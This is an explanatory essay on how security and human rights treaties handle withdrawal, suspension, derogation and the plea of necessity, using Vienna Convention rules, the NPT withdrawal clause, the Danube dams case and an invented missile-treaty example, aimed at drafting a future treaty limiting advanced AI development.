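# Withdrawal, derogation and emergency clauses in security treaties, and how to draft them for an AI treaty

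## The lawful ways for a state to stop performing a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, and its parties must perform it in good faith (*pacta sunt servanda*). But a promise not to build a weapon can become dangerous to keep once someone else starts building it. Modern arms control treaties commonly let a party leave when it decides that its supreme interests are in danger. Several human rights treaties instead let a party suspend some of its duties in an emergency, while a protected core stays in force. Anyone drafting a treaty to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence would have to choose between these models or combine them, because the parties would worry about rivals that cheat or never join.

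Default law governs whatever the negotiators did not cover in such clauses. Most of it comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since 1980 and has 119 parties by the United Nations' count. Some of the convention's rules also reflect custom, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, but lawyers disagree about which rules do.

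### An invented crisis

Suppose a treaty limits each of ten states to 200 medium-range missiles and lets inspectors count them. One party, Arland, learns from satellite pictures that its neighbour Borovia, which never joined the treaty, is building 500. Arland's generals want 400. The government's lawful options depend mostly on the terms the negotiators wrote years earlier.

If the treaty has a withdrawal clause, Arland can give notice, stay at 200 missiles until the notice period ends, and then build as many as it likes, but it also loses the right to inspect the other nine parties. Under a derogation clause, it could exceed the cap for as long as the emergency lasts, though it would still have to admit inspectors if the clause protected inspections. An exception might let every party keep unarmed training missiles outside the count, for example, but those would not help Arland against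 Borovia. A reservation would have helped only if Arland had made one when it joined. If no clause in the treaty helps, Arland can ask the other nine parties to release it or suspend the cap, and any one of them can refuse. As a last resort, it can build the missiles in violation of the treaty and plead necessity, arguing that the peril was grave enough to excuse the breach.

Treaties use some of these terms loosely, so we define them here. Withdrawal and denunciation both mean one state's act of ending its own membership, while termination ends the treaty for every party. If a treaty has only two parties, one state's withdrawal also terminates it (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). Suspension is a pause in performing some or all of the duties. Derogation is a suspension that the treaty itself permits in an emergency, within limits it sets, as in Article 4 of the International Covenant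 on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). An exception excludes certain conduct from a duty for all parties, so that conduct does not breach the treaty. A reservation is a statement a state makes on joining that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state.

It matters a good deal whether a state can use a device alone or needs the other parties' agreement. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, sorts the devices by this distinction and by the stage of the treaty's life at which each becomes available.

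| Route | Who may use it | For how long | What still binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal (denunciation) | One party, if the treaty or a default rule permits it or all the others consent | For good, once notice has run | The whole treaty until notice runs out; afterwards custom, and responsibility for earlier breaches |
| Termination | All parties together; one party alone in some two-party treaties | For good, for everyone | Custom, and rights and liabilities that arose earlier |
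| Suspension | All parties by consent; one party under a clause; parties facing a material breach | While the agreement or the ground lasts | Every duty outside the suspension, and a duty not to obstruct resumption |
| Derogation | One party, in an emergency of the kind the treaty describes | While the emergency lasts | The protected core and all other duties outside the derogation |
| Exception | Any party whose conduct fits it | As long as the treaty lasts | Everything outside the exception |
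| Reservation | One state, when it signs or joins | Until that state takes it back | Everything outside the reservation; other parties gain the same relief towards that state |
| Plea of necessity | One party facing a grave and imminent peril | While the peril lasts | The treaty itself; the plea excuses only the breach |

### Leaving with an exit clause, and without one

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a state may end, leave or suspend a treaty only on the treaty's own terms or on a ground in the Convention. Ordinarily, under Article 54, a party may leave either as the treaty provides or, at any time, with the consent of all the parties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a missile-defence agreement with Russia, in 2002, and North Korea announced its exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Both invoked withdrawal clauses in the treaties, so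 the exits themselves did not violate *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that states must perform their treaties in good faith, as Ahlström argues in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*. According to Helfer, an attempt to leave that ignores the clause's conditions has no effect, and a state that then stops performing remains a party, possibly one in breach.

The harder case is a treaty with no exit clause. In a 2010 study that Helfer reports, Koremenos and Nau found exit clauses in 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 treaties, but in fewer than half of the security agreements. Most treaties in the sample had only two parties, which may have lowered these figures. Under Article 56, a party may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless it shows that the parties intended to allow exit or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, it must give at least twelve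 months' notice.

The International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Convention's text, could not agree on which kinds of treaty imply such a right. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed treating all treaties without an exit clause as indefinite, with exceptions for types such as alliances and commercial treaties. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, preferred to sort treaties by type. He listed trade agreements, alliances, and treaties on technical cooperation and arbitration as ones a party could leave, and boundary settlements, peace treaties and disarmament treaties as ones that continue indefinitely. The Convention adopted neither scheme, and the words "nature of the treaty" are the compromise. Helfer notes that scholars and governments have argued over those words ever since. Arland could claim that no state would give up missiles for ever without a way back. The other nine could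 cite Waldock's list and point out that arms control negotiators know how to write an exit clause when they want one.

The best-documented dispute began in 1997, when North Korea tried to denounce the ICCPR, a human rights covenant with no exit clause. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, concluded that no party could leave. It reasoned that the omission was deliberate, since an optional protocol from the same negotiations had an exit clause, and that the rights in the covenant belonged to the people of the country, not its government. The UN Secretary-General reached the same result through Article 54, which required the consent of every other party. Denmark notified him that it did not consent. North Korea submitted an overdue report to the Committee in 2000, so it seems to have accepted that it was still a party.

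Other governments have been less careful. Senegal denounced two law-of-the-sea conventions in 1971 although neither had an exit clause, and Britain refused to recognise the denunciation. The United States quit a protocol on consular disputes, apparently without giving notice. The rule in Article 56 is law, but its force in practice depends on whether other parties object and whether the departing state cares.

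Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state that exercises a right to withdraw from or suspend a treaty must do so for the whole treaty, unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise. Arland, for example, could not denounce the missile cap and keep its right to inspect the other nine. A narrow exception applies when a ground in the Convention concerns only certain clauses. Those clauses must be separable from the rest, they must not have been an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and it must not be unjust to go on performing the remainder. A missile cap in a missile treaty would clearly fail that test. A drafter who wants a party in crisis to be able to drop one duty and keep the rest therefore has to say so in the text.

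### Pausing the treaty

The default rules on suspending a treaty are similar to those on leaving one. Under Article 57, the parties may suspend a treaty as its terms allow, or at any time if all of them consent. Article 58 also lets two or more parties suspend provisions between themselves alone, provided that the treaty does not prohibit it, the other parties' rights and duties are unaffected, and the suspension is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. This option is of little use for an arms limit, because if Arland and one ally released each other from the cap, the remaining eight parties would face two larger arsenals.

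During a suspension, the parties need not perform the suspended duties toward each other. Under Article 72, their legal relations otherwise continue, and they must refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. Removing the inspectors' cameras would presumably count as obstruction. Building 200 extra missiles might or might not count, so a careful drafter would settle the point in advance by requiring the state to dismantle them or store them under seal.

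### Breach and changed circumstances

Two of the grounds in the Convention look at first as if they might help Arland. Article 60 deals with material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty without legal ground or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may then terminate or suspend. With more parties the options are more graded:

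- all the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards the offender or altogether;
- a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender;
- any other party may suspend the treaty for itself, if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes everyone's position.

An arms limit fits the last description well, because one secret arsenal endangers every state that complied. But no single party to a multilateral treaty can use Article 60 to terminate it, and Arland cannot use the article at all, because Borovia never joined the treaty and only a party can breach it. If Borovia were breaking another treaty or a general rule of international law, that might justify countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state takes to make the wrongdoer comply), but it would not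 be grounds for ending the missile treaty.

Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, seems closer to Arland's complaint. A party may not invoke such a change unless the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. Arland might manage to show that Borovia's weakness was an essential basis of its consent, but it would have trouble with the other conditions. The risk that a neighbour outside the treaty will arm is among the first things a defence ministry considers before signing, so Borovia's programme is hard to call unforeseen. The programme has made compliance more dangerous, but the obligation is still 200 missiles.

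A state that has a valid ground under the Convention must still follow a slow procedure. Under Article 65, it must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. It may go ahead if no party objects. Otherwise, the parties must seek a settlement by peaceful means, and if they have not reached one within twelve months of the objection, any party may start conciliation under the Convention's annex. The two sides then have 60 days to choose conciliators, who have another 60 days to choose a chairman, and the commission has a year after that to report. The process can take about 28 months from the objection, and the report is not binding. A notice of withdrawal under the treaty's own clause instead follows the treaty's timetable. In either case, a state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect,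 which is useful if it gave notice in order to bargain.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity is an excuse under the law of state responsibility, which determines what a state owes when it has broken an obligation and when the breach is excused. Whether a treaty is in force is a separate question, governed by the law of treaties. The main written statement of the necessity excuse is Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state may plead necessity only if its act was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation or of the international community as a whole. The 1980 version also ruled out the plea where the state had contributed to the emergency, or where the treaty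 explicitly or implicitly excluded it.

A state that pleads necessity admits that the treaty still applies and that its conduct would be unlawful without the emergency. The plea might spare Arland from liability for building its extra missiles, but Arland would remain a party to the treaty.

### The Danube dams

A dispute about two dams showed how strictly judges read these rules. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of locks and power stations on the Danube, mainly at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. In May 1989 Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros, fearing for the river's ecology and Budapest's drinking water, and in October it abandoned the dam there. Czechoslovakia responded with Variant C, a substitute scheme on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. That October Czechoslovakia dammed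 the river and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of its water into the canal that feeds the Gabčíkovo power station. Slovakia later took over the Czechoslovak side of the case.

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice considered a 1977 treaty that had no exit clause. The court saw no sign that the parties had meant to allow exit from a long-term joint investment. Hungary therefore had to rely on the general grounds, and it argued five of them: necessity, impossibility of performance, changed circumstances, material breach, and new norms of environmental law.

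On necessity, the Court readily accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but Hungary failed to meet nearly all the other conditions. Its own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that it could not evaluate the ecological effects without years of further measurement, and the judges held that merely fearing a possible peril was not enough. A distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is already certain and inevitable. Hungary also had other means available, such as continuing to discharge gravel into the river to stop the bed from eroding, or purifying river water for Budapest. Their higher cost did not matter. Hungary had also helped to cause the situation by asking for slower work in 1983 and then agreeing to faster work in February 1989, three months before it stopped. The judges added that a state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether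 it has met the conditions.

Even if Hungary had established necessity, it would have gained little, because the Court held that necessity does not terminate a treaty. The treaty may lie dormant while the emergency lasts, but the duty to comply revives as soon as the emergency ends. Hungary conceded that it would still have had to compensate its partner.

The Court also rejected Hungary's argument from changed circumstances, even though communist rule had collapsed in both countries, markets had replaced their planned economies, and the project looked less profitable than in 1977. It reasoned that the treaty was about electricity, floods and navigation, so the political and economic systems of the time were not an essential basis of the parties' consent, and that profits had not fallen far enough to transform the obligations radically. It also found that new environmental knowledge was not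 completely unforeseen, because the treaty contained articles for taking such developments into account. Providing carefully for change in a treaty therefore makes it harder for a party to cite change as a reason to leave.

The Court held that Hungary's notice did not end the treaty. It rejected Hungary's impossibility argument because the treaty let the parties adjust the project by negotiation, and because Hungary's own failure to build had done most to prevent joint operation. The breach argument failed because Czechoslovakia did not act unlawfully until it put Variant C into operation in October 1992, five months after the notice. The Court refused to excuse that diversion as a countermeasure because it was out of proportion to Hungary's wrong.

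This judgment would not help Arland much. Arland's pictures show missiles under construction, not an attack that is certain to come. It could buy missile defences or seek an ally's guarantee, and the expense of these options would not excuse breaking the cap. If it built the extra missiles anyway and judges accepted its plea, it would have to return to the cap as soon as the danger passed. The case is an imperfect guide to security treaties because it concerned a construction project. A court might take a military threat more seriously than the risk of silt, but Arland could hardly count on that.

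This is why negotiators write express clauses. Helfer observes that in most arms control treaties that permit withdrawal, the departing state must give its reasons but decides for itself whether the facts justify leaving. Under the rule on necessity, by contrast, others may judge the claim. A fixed notice period replaces the open-ended procedure of Article 65, and a ground such as "extraordinary events" covers dangers the parties foresaw as well as those not yet certain. Under such a clause, Arland could leave lawfully on a known date without proving anything to a court, and the other nine would know how long they had to persuade it to stay.

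## Choosing between a right to leave and a right to suspend

Arland's treaty could have included a right to leave, a right to suspend the cap, or both. Arms control treaties usually allow withdrawal but not derogation, and the ICCPR does the reverse.

One reason for the difference is that an arms limit is an exchange. Each of the ten states stays at 200 missiles because the others do. If Arland could suspend the cap and remain a party, the other nine would still have to stay at 200 while it built up to 400. Under a human rights treaty, a government owes its duties mainly to the people under its own rule, and other governments would gain little from being released from their own duties in return. They can tolerate a temporary suspension fairly easily, whereas an exit would remove the treaty's protection from the people who need it.

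### North Korea's attempt to leave the ICCPR

In August 1997, North Korea tested the lack of an exit clause in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). Evatt (1998), in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, traces the dispute to a UN sub-commission whose 26 members served in a personal capacity. The sub-commission was debating a resolution urging North Korea to respect the right to leave one's country and to send the Human Rights Committee a report that was nearly ten years late. North Korea warned that it would withdraw from the covenant if the resolution passed. It passed on 21 August by 13 votes to 9, with three abstentions.

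Two days later the foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, wrote to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. The United Nations' *Notification de la Republique populaire democratique de Coree* (1997) reproduces his letter. He called the withdrawal an act of self-defence and denied that any international rule or procedure could restrict it. He also complained of American and South Korean military exercises then under way. He did not ask to suspend any rights, and he promised that the government would go on protecting rights beyond what the covenant required. He was objecting to criticism, which a derogation clause would not have addressed.

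The UN's lawyers replied on 23 September. North Korea had never joined the Vienna Convention, and the Convention does not apply retroactively to a 1966 treaty, but the lawyers applied Article 56 as a statement of customary law. They argued that the negotiators had left out an exit clause on purpose, citing the exit clauses in the optional protocol, the European human rights convention of 1950 and the racial discrimination convention of 1965. The covenant itself has a narrower exit clause in Article 41, which lets a state withdraw its consent to complaints by other states. On whether the nature of the treaty implied a right to leave, the lawyers quoted Francis Vallat, the British delegate who had introduced that wording and meant it for treaties that were "intrinsically temporary in character". They also found that circumstances had not changed, since the covenant had not created the sub-commission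 and the resolution did not alter North Korea's obligations.

North Korea could therefore withdraw only if every other party consented, and in November Annan circulated the correspondence to all of them. The Human Rights Committee had already answered on 29 October in General Comment 26, a formal statement of how it reads the covenant. The comment says that the rights belong to the people, a principle the Committee had earlier applied to the states of the former Yugoslavia to hold that people keep the covenant's protection even when their state breaks up. Evatt notes that the Committee did concede to North Korea that only the Committee, not the sub-commission, could demand the overdue report.

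Before North Korea tried to leave the covenant, the Netherlands had considered doing so after the Committee decided two cases against it in 1987. Those decisions would have required considerable changes to Dutch social security law. The government did not pursue the matter after a legal opinion advised that it could not denounce the covenant.

So the lack of an exit clause kept a state that took legal advice bound by the treaty, but it kept North Korea a party only formally. This did very little harm to the other parties, since none of them depended on North Korean compliance for their safety. In an arms treaty, the same outcome could be dangerous. If one of ten parties denied being bound, refused inspectors and built what it liked, the other nine would have no agreed date on which to start adjusting their defences.

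### What easy exit gains and costs

An exit clause makes states more willing to join a treaty and to accept deeper commitments. Helfer compares the clause to an insurance policy, because a state that can easily leave if the treaty turns out badly has less to fear from joining. Without an exit clause, Arland might have insisted on a cap of 500 missiles or refused to join.

Once the treaty is in force, the same clause has drawbacks. A party may leave, or credibly threaten to leave, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others anticipate this and invest less in complying. A state that scraps its missile factories risks another party giving notice before it can rebuild them, so if leaving is easy, it will be tempted to keep them. But if the conditions for leaving are too onerous, states may refuse to join, or they may join and then violate the treaty on a large scale when compliance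 becomes unexpectedly burdensome. Helfer advises setting conditions that deter opportunists without frightening off the states the treaty needs. This is sound advice, but a drafter still has to work out how strict the conditions should be.

An exit clause in an arms limit also gives the other parties warning, because a departing state has to announce what it is doing, while a state that cheats tries to hide it. Helfer (2005) writes in *Exiting Treaties* that a government that follows the rules for leaving and opens itself to scrutiny shows a kind of respect for the law. The worst precedent he recalls is that of Germany, Italy and Japan, which left the League of Nations in the decade before the Second World War and so avoided even its mild sanctions. That experience partly explains why the UN Charter has no exit clause.

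Some governments withdraw to win concessions. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural body, in the 1980s. It stopped funding both, and rejoined after they had changed their behaviour. The Soviet Union and its allies had left and rejoined several UN agencies in the 1950s. Each time, the other members had to decide how much to concede without knowing whether the departure would be temporary. A right to suspend gives a dissatisfied party a milder threat and keeps it inside the treaty during the dispute.

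### Why suspending should cost something

A suspension clause involves much the same trade-off as an exit clause, but it also excuses a party when the others most need it to comply. If suspending carried no burden, every government under pressure would claim an emergency. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) offers the best-known answer, which Helfer summarises. States face domestic political shocks that they cannot predict, so a rigid treaty breaks down when one arrives. An escape clause lets a state suspend its obligations without leaving the treaty, provided that it accepts a burden in return, such as compensating the states it has harmed or submitting to an international monitoring body. The burden has to be heavy enough to deter governments from suspending for mere convenience, but light enough that a government in real trouble will accept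 it and stay.

An invented example shows how these limits work. Suppose that a year inside the treaty is worth +10 to a state in normal times, and that 95 per cent of years are normal. In the other 5 per cent a real crisis comes, and complying through it costs 300. Staying outside is worth zero. With no escape, the average year inside is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = 9.5 − 15 = −5.5,

so the state does not join, even though the treaty would benefit it in 19 years out of 20.

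Now suppose the state can suspend its duties in a crisis, losing *f* by doing so but otherwise breaking even that year. The average year is then worth 9.5 − 0.05*f*, which is positive if *f* is below 190. But the other parties cannot tell whether a crisis is real. Suppose that in a normal year the state would gain 10 by complying, or 40 by declaring a false emergency and breaking the limit. It will cheat if 40 − *f* is more than 10, so *f* must exceed 30 to deter it.

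| Cost of suspending (*f*) | Average year for an honest party | Net gain from a false emergency, compared with complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 30 | Joins, but is tempted to cheat |
| 20 | 8.5 | 10 | Joins, but is tempted to cheat |
| 40 | 7.5 | −10 | Joins and suspends only in a real crisis |
| 150 | 2 | −120 | Joins and suspends only in a real crisis |
| 200 | −0.5 | −170 | Does not join |

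Any cost between 30 and 190 works, but a drafter would want one near the bottom of that range because honest states bear it too. Setting it somewhat above 30 is still sensible, since nobody knows the true gain from cheating.

If a treaty offers a right to leave as well as a right to suspend, easy exit limits what it can charge for suspension. On these numbers, a state in a crisis can expect 19 normal years before its next crisis, worth 190 in all if it values future years as much as the present one. Such a state would pay up to 190 to suspend and stay, even if it could leave free of charge. A government that looks only five years ahead would expect at most 50 in future benefits, so it would leave rather than pay 100.

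### What the example leaves out

The example's most serious omission is harm that cannot be undone. It treats a false emergency as a gain of 40 in one year, after which everything returns to normal. That may be roughly true of a tariff, but a state that uses a false emergency to test a nuclear weapon keeps the knowledge afterwards. Suppose the false emergency brings the usual 40 and then a lasting advantage over the other parties worth 20 a year for ten years. The total gain is 240, so *f* must exceed 230 to deter cheating. If an honest state still only breaks even in a real crisis, because its new weapons merely offset the danger, it will not join if *f* is above 190. No value of *f* satisfies both conditions, so for acts of this kind the drafter has to exclude them from the right to suspend or make suspension depend on someone else's permission.

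The example also includes only the effects on the state that suspends. Its partners may suffer far more than *f*, and a later payment could not make up for the destruction of a city. If several parties faced the same crisis, they would all suspend together, and the treaty would stop working when its limits mattered most. The example also assumes that somebody collects the payment.

Trade law suggests that this last assumption is shaky. From 1947 to 1994, Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) let a member raise trade barriers temporarily when unforeseen developments led to imports that seriously injured its producers. If it did not compensate the exporting countries, they could withdraw concessions of equal value. This looks much like the clause that Rosendorff and Milner recommend. Members invoked the article 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but according to research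 by Pelc that Helfer reports, compensation and retaliation declined to a trivial role. Governments instead began requiring the escaping state to prove that it met stated conditions. Other states could challenge that claim before a dispute body, as they did when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002.

Requiring proof of an emergency can deter false claims without penalizing honest states. If reviewers never condemn an honest state and catch half of the false emergencies, a penalty above 60 on those they catch is enough to deter cheating. But arms treaties rarely have a reviewer with the access, speed and authority to do this.

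Under human rights treaties, a government that suspends its obligations may have to answer to its own courts and voters. Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss studied derogations and states of emergency worldwide from 1976 to 2007. They found that the countries most likely to derogate were stable democracies with strong courts and with voters who could remove the government. They argue that these governments derogate to buy time, by showing judges and voters that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. Governments that are not accountable in this way have little reason to derogate formally. When they do, they tend not to specify which rights they are suspending, and they keep the measures going for years. In a separate 2011 study, Neumayer found that autocracies increased their violations during declared emergencies, including violations of rights that no emergency permits them to suspend,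 but he found no such increase in democracies. The same clause can therefore restrain some parties much more than others. An arms treaty between democracies and autocracies cannot rely on domestic courts to hold every party to account for suspending its obligations, so it would have to impose consequences from outside.

### How often states leave, and what happens to them

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) found exit clauses in 60 per cent of a random sample of treaties. The sample is small, so sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 52 to 68 per cent. Almost all the human rights agreements in the sample had exit clauses, so the ICCPR is unusual among human rights treaties in lacking one. The low share among security agreements seems to contradict the claim that arms control treaties normally allow exit, but the security category is presumably wider than arms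 control, and most treaties in the sample were bilateral.

States do use withdrawal clauses. Helfer counted 1,546 denunciations and withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004. They were concentrated in 191 treaties (3.5 per cent), and the rate of exit stayed level or fell only slightly over fifty years. A right to leave evidently does not make most treaties collapse, which is mildly reassuring, though many of these agreements require so little that no member would have a reason to leave.

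Leaving a treaty also harms a state's diplomatic relations, whatever the exit clause says. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) tested whether states become less willing to make treaties with a country that has left one they shared. He studied 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty while others stayed. For each case, he counted the treaties that the leaver had already joined and the remaining members later ratified. He compared these members with states outside the abandoned treaty that had similar trade, power, political systems and earlier treaty ties with the leaver. This difference-in-differences design measures how the gap between the two groups changes after the exit, so lasting differences between them do not distort the result.

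Over the seven years from the exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties relative to the comparison group. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, Schmidt calculates that this means 339 ratifications instead of an expected 368. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour even though they also knew about the exit, which counts against the idea that leaving damages a state's reputation everywhere. The decline among remaining members was larger when a major power left or when the treaty had many members. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment.

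His main case study is France, which withdrew from NATO's agreement on the status of forces in 1966. Its allies had long expected this, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered his officials not to retaliate, but senior American and West German officials sought harsher terms from France in the talks that followed. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France for several years, but their cooperation had returned to its earlier level by 1972.

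This evidence is weak for drafters of an arms treaty because only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The data also omit states that stopped complying without giving notice, and include many exits that few people noticed. Schmidt expects both problems to make the measured effect smaller than the true one. Even so, a loss of 29 ratifications across 25 countries would hardly stop a government that believed its survival was at stake. It might make a government that was merely irritated reconsider, which is roughly what the consequences of leaving should do.

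### Whether exit clauses draw states in

There is less evidence for the other half of Helfer's argument, that a way out encourages states to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, a draft paper by Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), coded the exit clauses of 619 environmental agreements and modelled which states signed them between 2004 and 2014. Agreements with no stated notice period had roughly half the odds of attracting another signature that agreements requiring twelve months' notice had. Some of those with no stated period may not have allowed exit at all, so the result fits the insurance argument.

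The other findings fit it less well. Agreements that let a party leave in under a year were also less likely to attract a signature than those requiring twelve months, while those requiring more than a year had over ten times the odds of attracting one. States seem to have cared about how quickly their partners could leave, as well as how quickly they could leave themselves. But only about 2 per cent of the agreements had notice periods that long, and the effect was reversed in the data for 1994 to 2004, so the result is a weak basis for drafting.

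The same study rated flexibility inside each treaty on a three-point scale covering reservations, amendments and exceptions to particular provisions. Each additional point roughly doubled the odds that a state would sign. These devices are closer to a right to suspend than to a right to leave, so the finding modestly supports offering relief within a treaty. States were also more likely to sign when they had already accepted the same notice period in other agreements, and going from one such agreement to four again roughly doubled the odds. Peacock and colleagues attribute this to officials' preference for clauses they know. If they are right, a new kind of crisis clause may put governments off simply because it is unfamiliar, although the stakes in a security treaty would probably make them read it more carefully.

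### Fixed terms and renewal

Negotiators can also limit how long parties must commit. A treaty might end after five years unless the parties renew it. Or it might continue indefinitely but bar withdrawal for an opening period, or allow it only at fixed intervals; Helfer lists both among the standard types of exit clause. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change barred withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a withdrawal clause and an initial term of 25 years, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

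A short fixed term cannot replace a crisis clause, because it makes the expected loss smaller but does not turn it into a gain. In the invented example, a five-year treaty with no escape is worth −5.5 a year, or −27.5 in total, and the chance of at least one crisis in those five years is about 23 per cent. A fixed term can, however, deal with a risk that changes slowly. With the same payoffs, a state would join without any escape as long as the yearly chance of a crisis was below about 3.2 per cent. If Arland thinks the chance is 1 per cent today but fears that Borovia's industry will push it to 5 per cent within a decade, it can safely accept a five-year treaty and reassess the risk when it ends.

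Renewal also changes who has to act. Under an exit clause, the treaty continues unless a state chooses to leave, and that state suffers the diplomatic damage Schmidt measured. When a term runs out, a party can end its commitment by doing nothing, and if renewal needs unanimity, a single refusal ends the treaty for all ten parties. Each party can then demand concessions, and in the last year or two of the term a prudent defence ministry will start preparing for the treaty to lapse. A drafter who wants regular reconsideration without these problems can have the treaty continue after each term unless a stated majority votes to end it. Any single state that objects would then have to leave under the exit clause.

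## Wording the grounds for withdrawal

The best-known supreme-interests clause is Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In that treaty, five nuclear-armed states agreed to pursue disarmament and every other party promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its country's supreme interests in danger. The party must give all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, stating what the events were.

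Arland could easily use such a clause, because its neighbour's 500 missiles are clearly related to the treaty's subject. The wording matters more when a government has a weak reason for withdrawing, or one it would rather not give.

### The clause phrase by phrase

The clause describes withdrawal as something a party does "in exercising its national sovereignty". These words set no condition that other states could test. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, connect them with the Soviet view that a state could always leave a treaty. The Soviet Union feared that an exit clause would suggest otherwise unless it mentioned sovereignty. The Vienna Convention recognises no right that broad, but lawyers still cite the phrase when they want to read the rest of the clause leniently.

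The words "if it decides" matter much more. Joyner (2012) points out in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* that they come before all the conditions, so the departing state judges each one for itself. The final sentence of the clause has the same effect, because it requires the notice to list only the events that the state itself "regards" as having jeopardized its interests.

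Nobody defined "extraordinary events". Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, concludes that such an event must be out of the ordinary but, unlike a change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention, need not be a surprise. Evans also discusses a narrower reading, which would limit the term to events that the parties could not foresee or thought very unlikely. But during the negotiations many governments treated a breach by another party as a reason to leave, and any signatory can foresee a breach.

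Outsiders can most easily dispute whether a state's grounds for withdrawal relate to the treaty's subject matter. Nuclear threats, a neighbour's weapons programme or a failure to disarm would all relate to it. Economic sanctions might not, though a government could reply that an arms treaty is about national security and that nearly everything it fears is a matter of national security too.

The events must already "have jeopardized" the state's interests. Brazil wanted to cover circumstances that "may arise", and Nigeria wanted to add developments "likely to jeopardize" a country's national interests. Neither amendment succeeded, so under the text a danger that a government only expects is not enough. But jeopardy is itself a kind of risk, so Arland need not wait for one of Borovia's missiles to land before it withdraws. The missiles endanger Arland once they exist, and perhaps once the factory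 is running.

Other governments can check whether they received a notice, when it arrived and whether it stated any events, and they can often find out whether those events took place. But they cannot, at least on the face of the text, substitute their own opinion for the departing state's on whether the events were grave enough to justify withdrawal.

### From a list of events to a general formula

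The clause began as something stricter. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, with a withdrawal clause that listed particular events. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, tell the story as former NPT negotiators, one American and one Soviet. The talks on the test ban considered three grounds for leaving:

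- another party had broken the treaty;
- a state outside the treaty had set off nuclear explosions that might endanger the departing state's security;
- someone had set off explosions that would be either a breach or a danger, but nobody could tell who.

The draft would also have let a party that wanted to leave call a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

The drafters were plainly thinking of China, which nobody expected to join. The American negotiators thought that senators might insist on a right to resume testing if China tested a bomb, which it first did in 1964. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted no wording that hinted at China. He also held that a state could drop any obligation that came to conflict with its supreme interests. In Moscow in 1963, the negotiators therefore replaced the list with the phrase about extraordinary events, which covered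 a Chinese test without mentioning one, and left out the conference. The Partial Test Ban Treaty required a withdrawing state to notify the other parties but not to give reasons.

When American and Soviet negotiators reused this text for the NPT, they added that the notice must also go to the Security Council and must state the events prompting withdrawal. Both additions stayed, despite objections from Brazil and Romania. Brazil said the Council had no business taking part in withdrawals from treaties. Romania wanted to delete the statement of events, arguing that only the government concerned could decide what its notice contained. The Soviet delegate replied that the other parties should hear the reasons from the departing state itself, and that the Council would do its work better if it knew them.

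Several governments tried to make the grounds more specific. Egypt argued that withdrawal should depend on a breach, or on someone supplying nuclear weapons to another state, rather than on "absolute discretionary power". Burma wanted a failure to pursue disarmament to count as grounds. Nigeria proposed including a neighbour's refusal to join, if it threatened the regional balance of power. Canada criticised Nigeria's proposal, mainly because it might delay ratification.

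The vague wording survived partly because it suited governments with different worries. West Germany and Italy were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons for good when NATO might dissolve, and they could read the clause as letting them withdraw if it did. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, named the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds for withdrawal.

Later treaties kept the test almost word for word. They differ mainly in who receives the explanation.

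| Treaty and article | Who receives the notice | Must it state the events? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), Article IV | All other parties | No |
| NPT (1968), Article X | All other parties and the Security Council | Yes |
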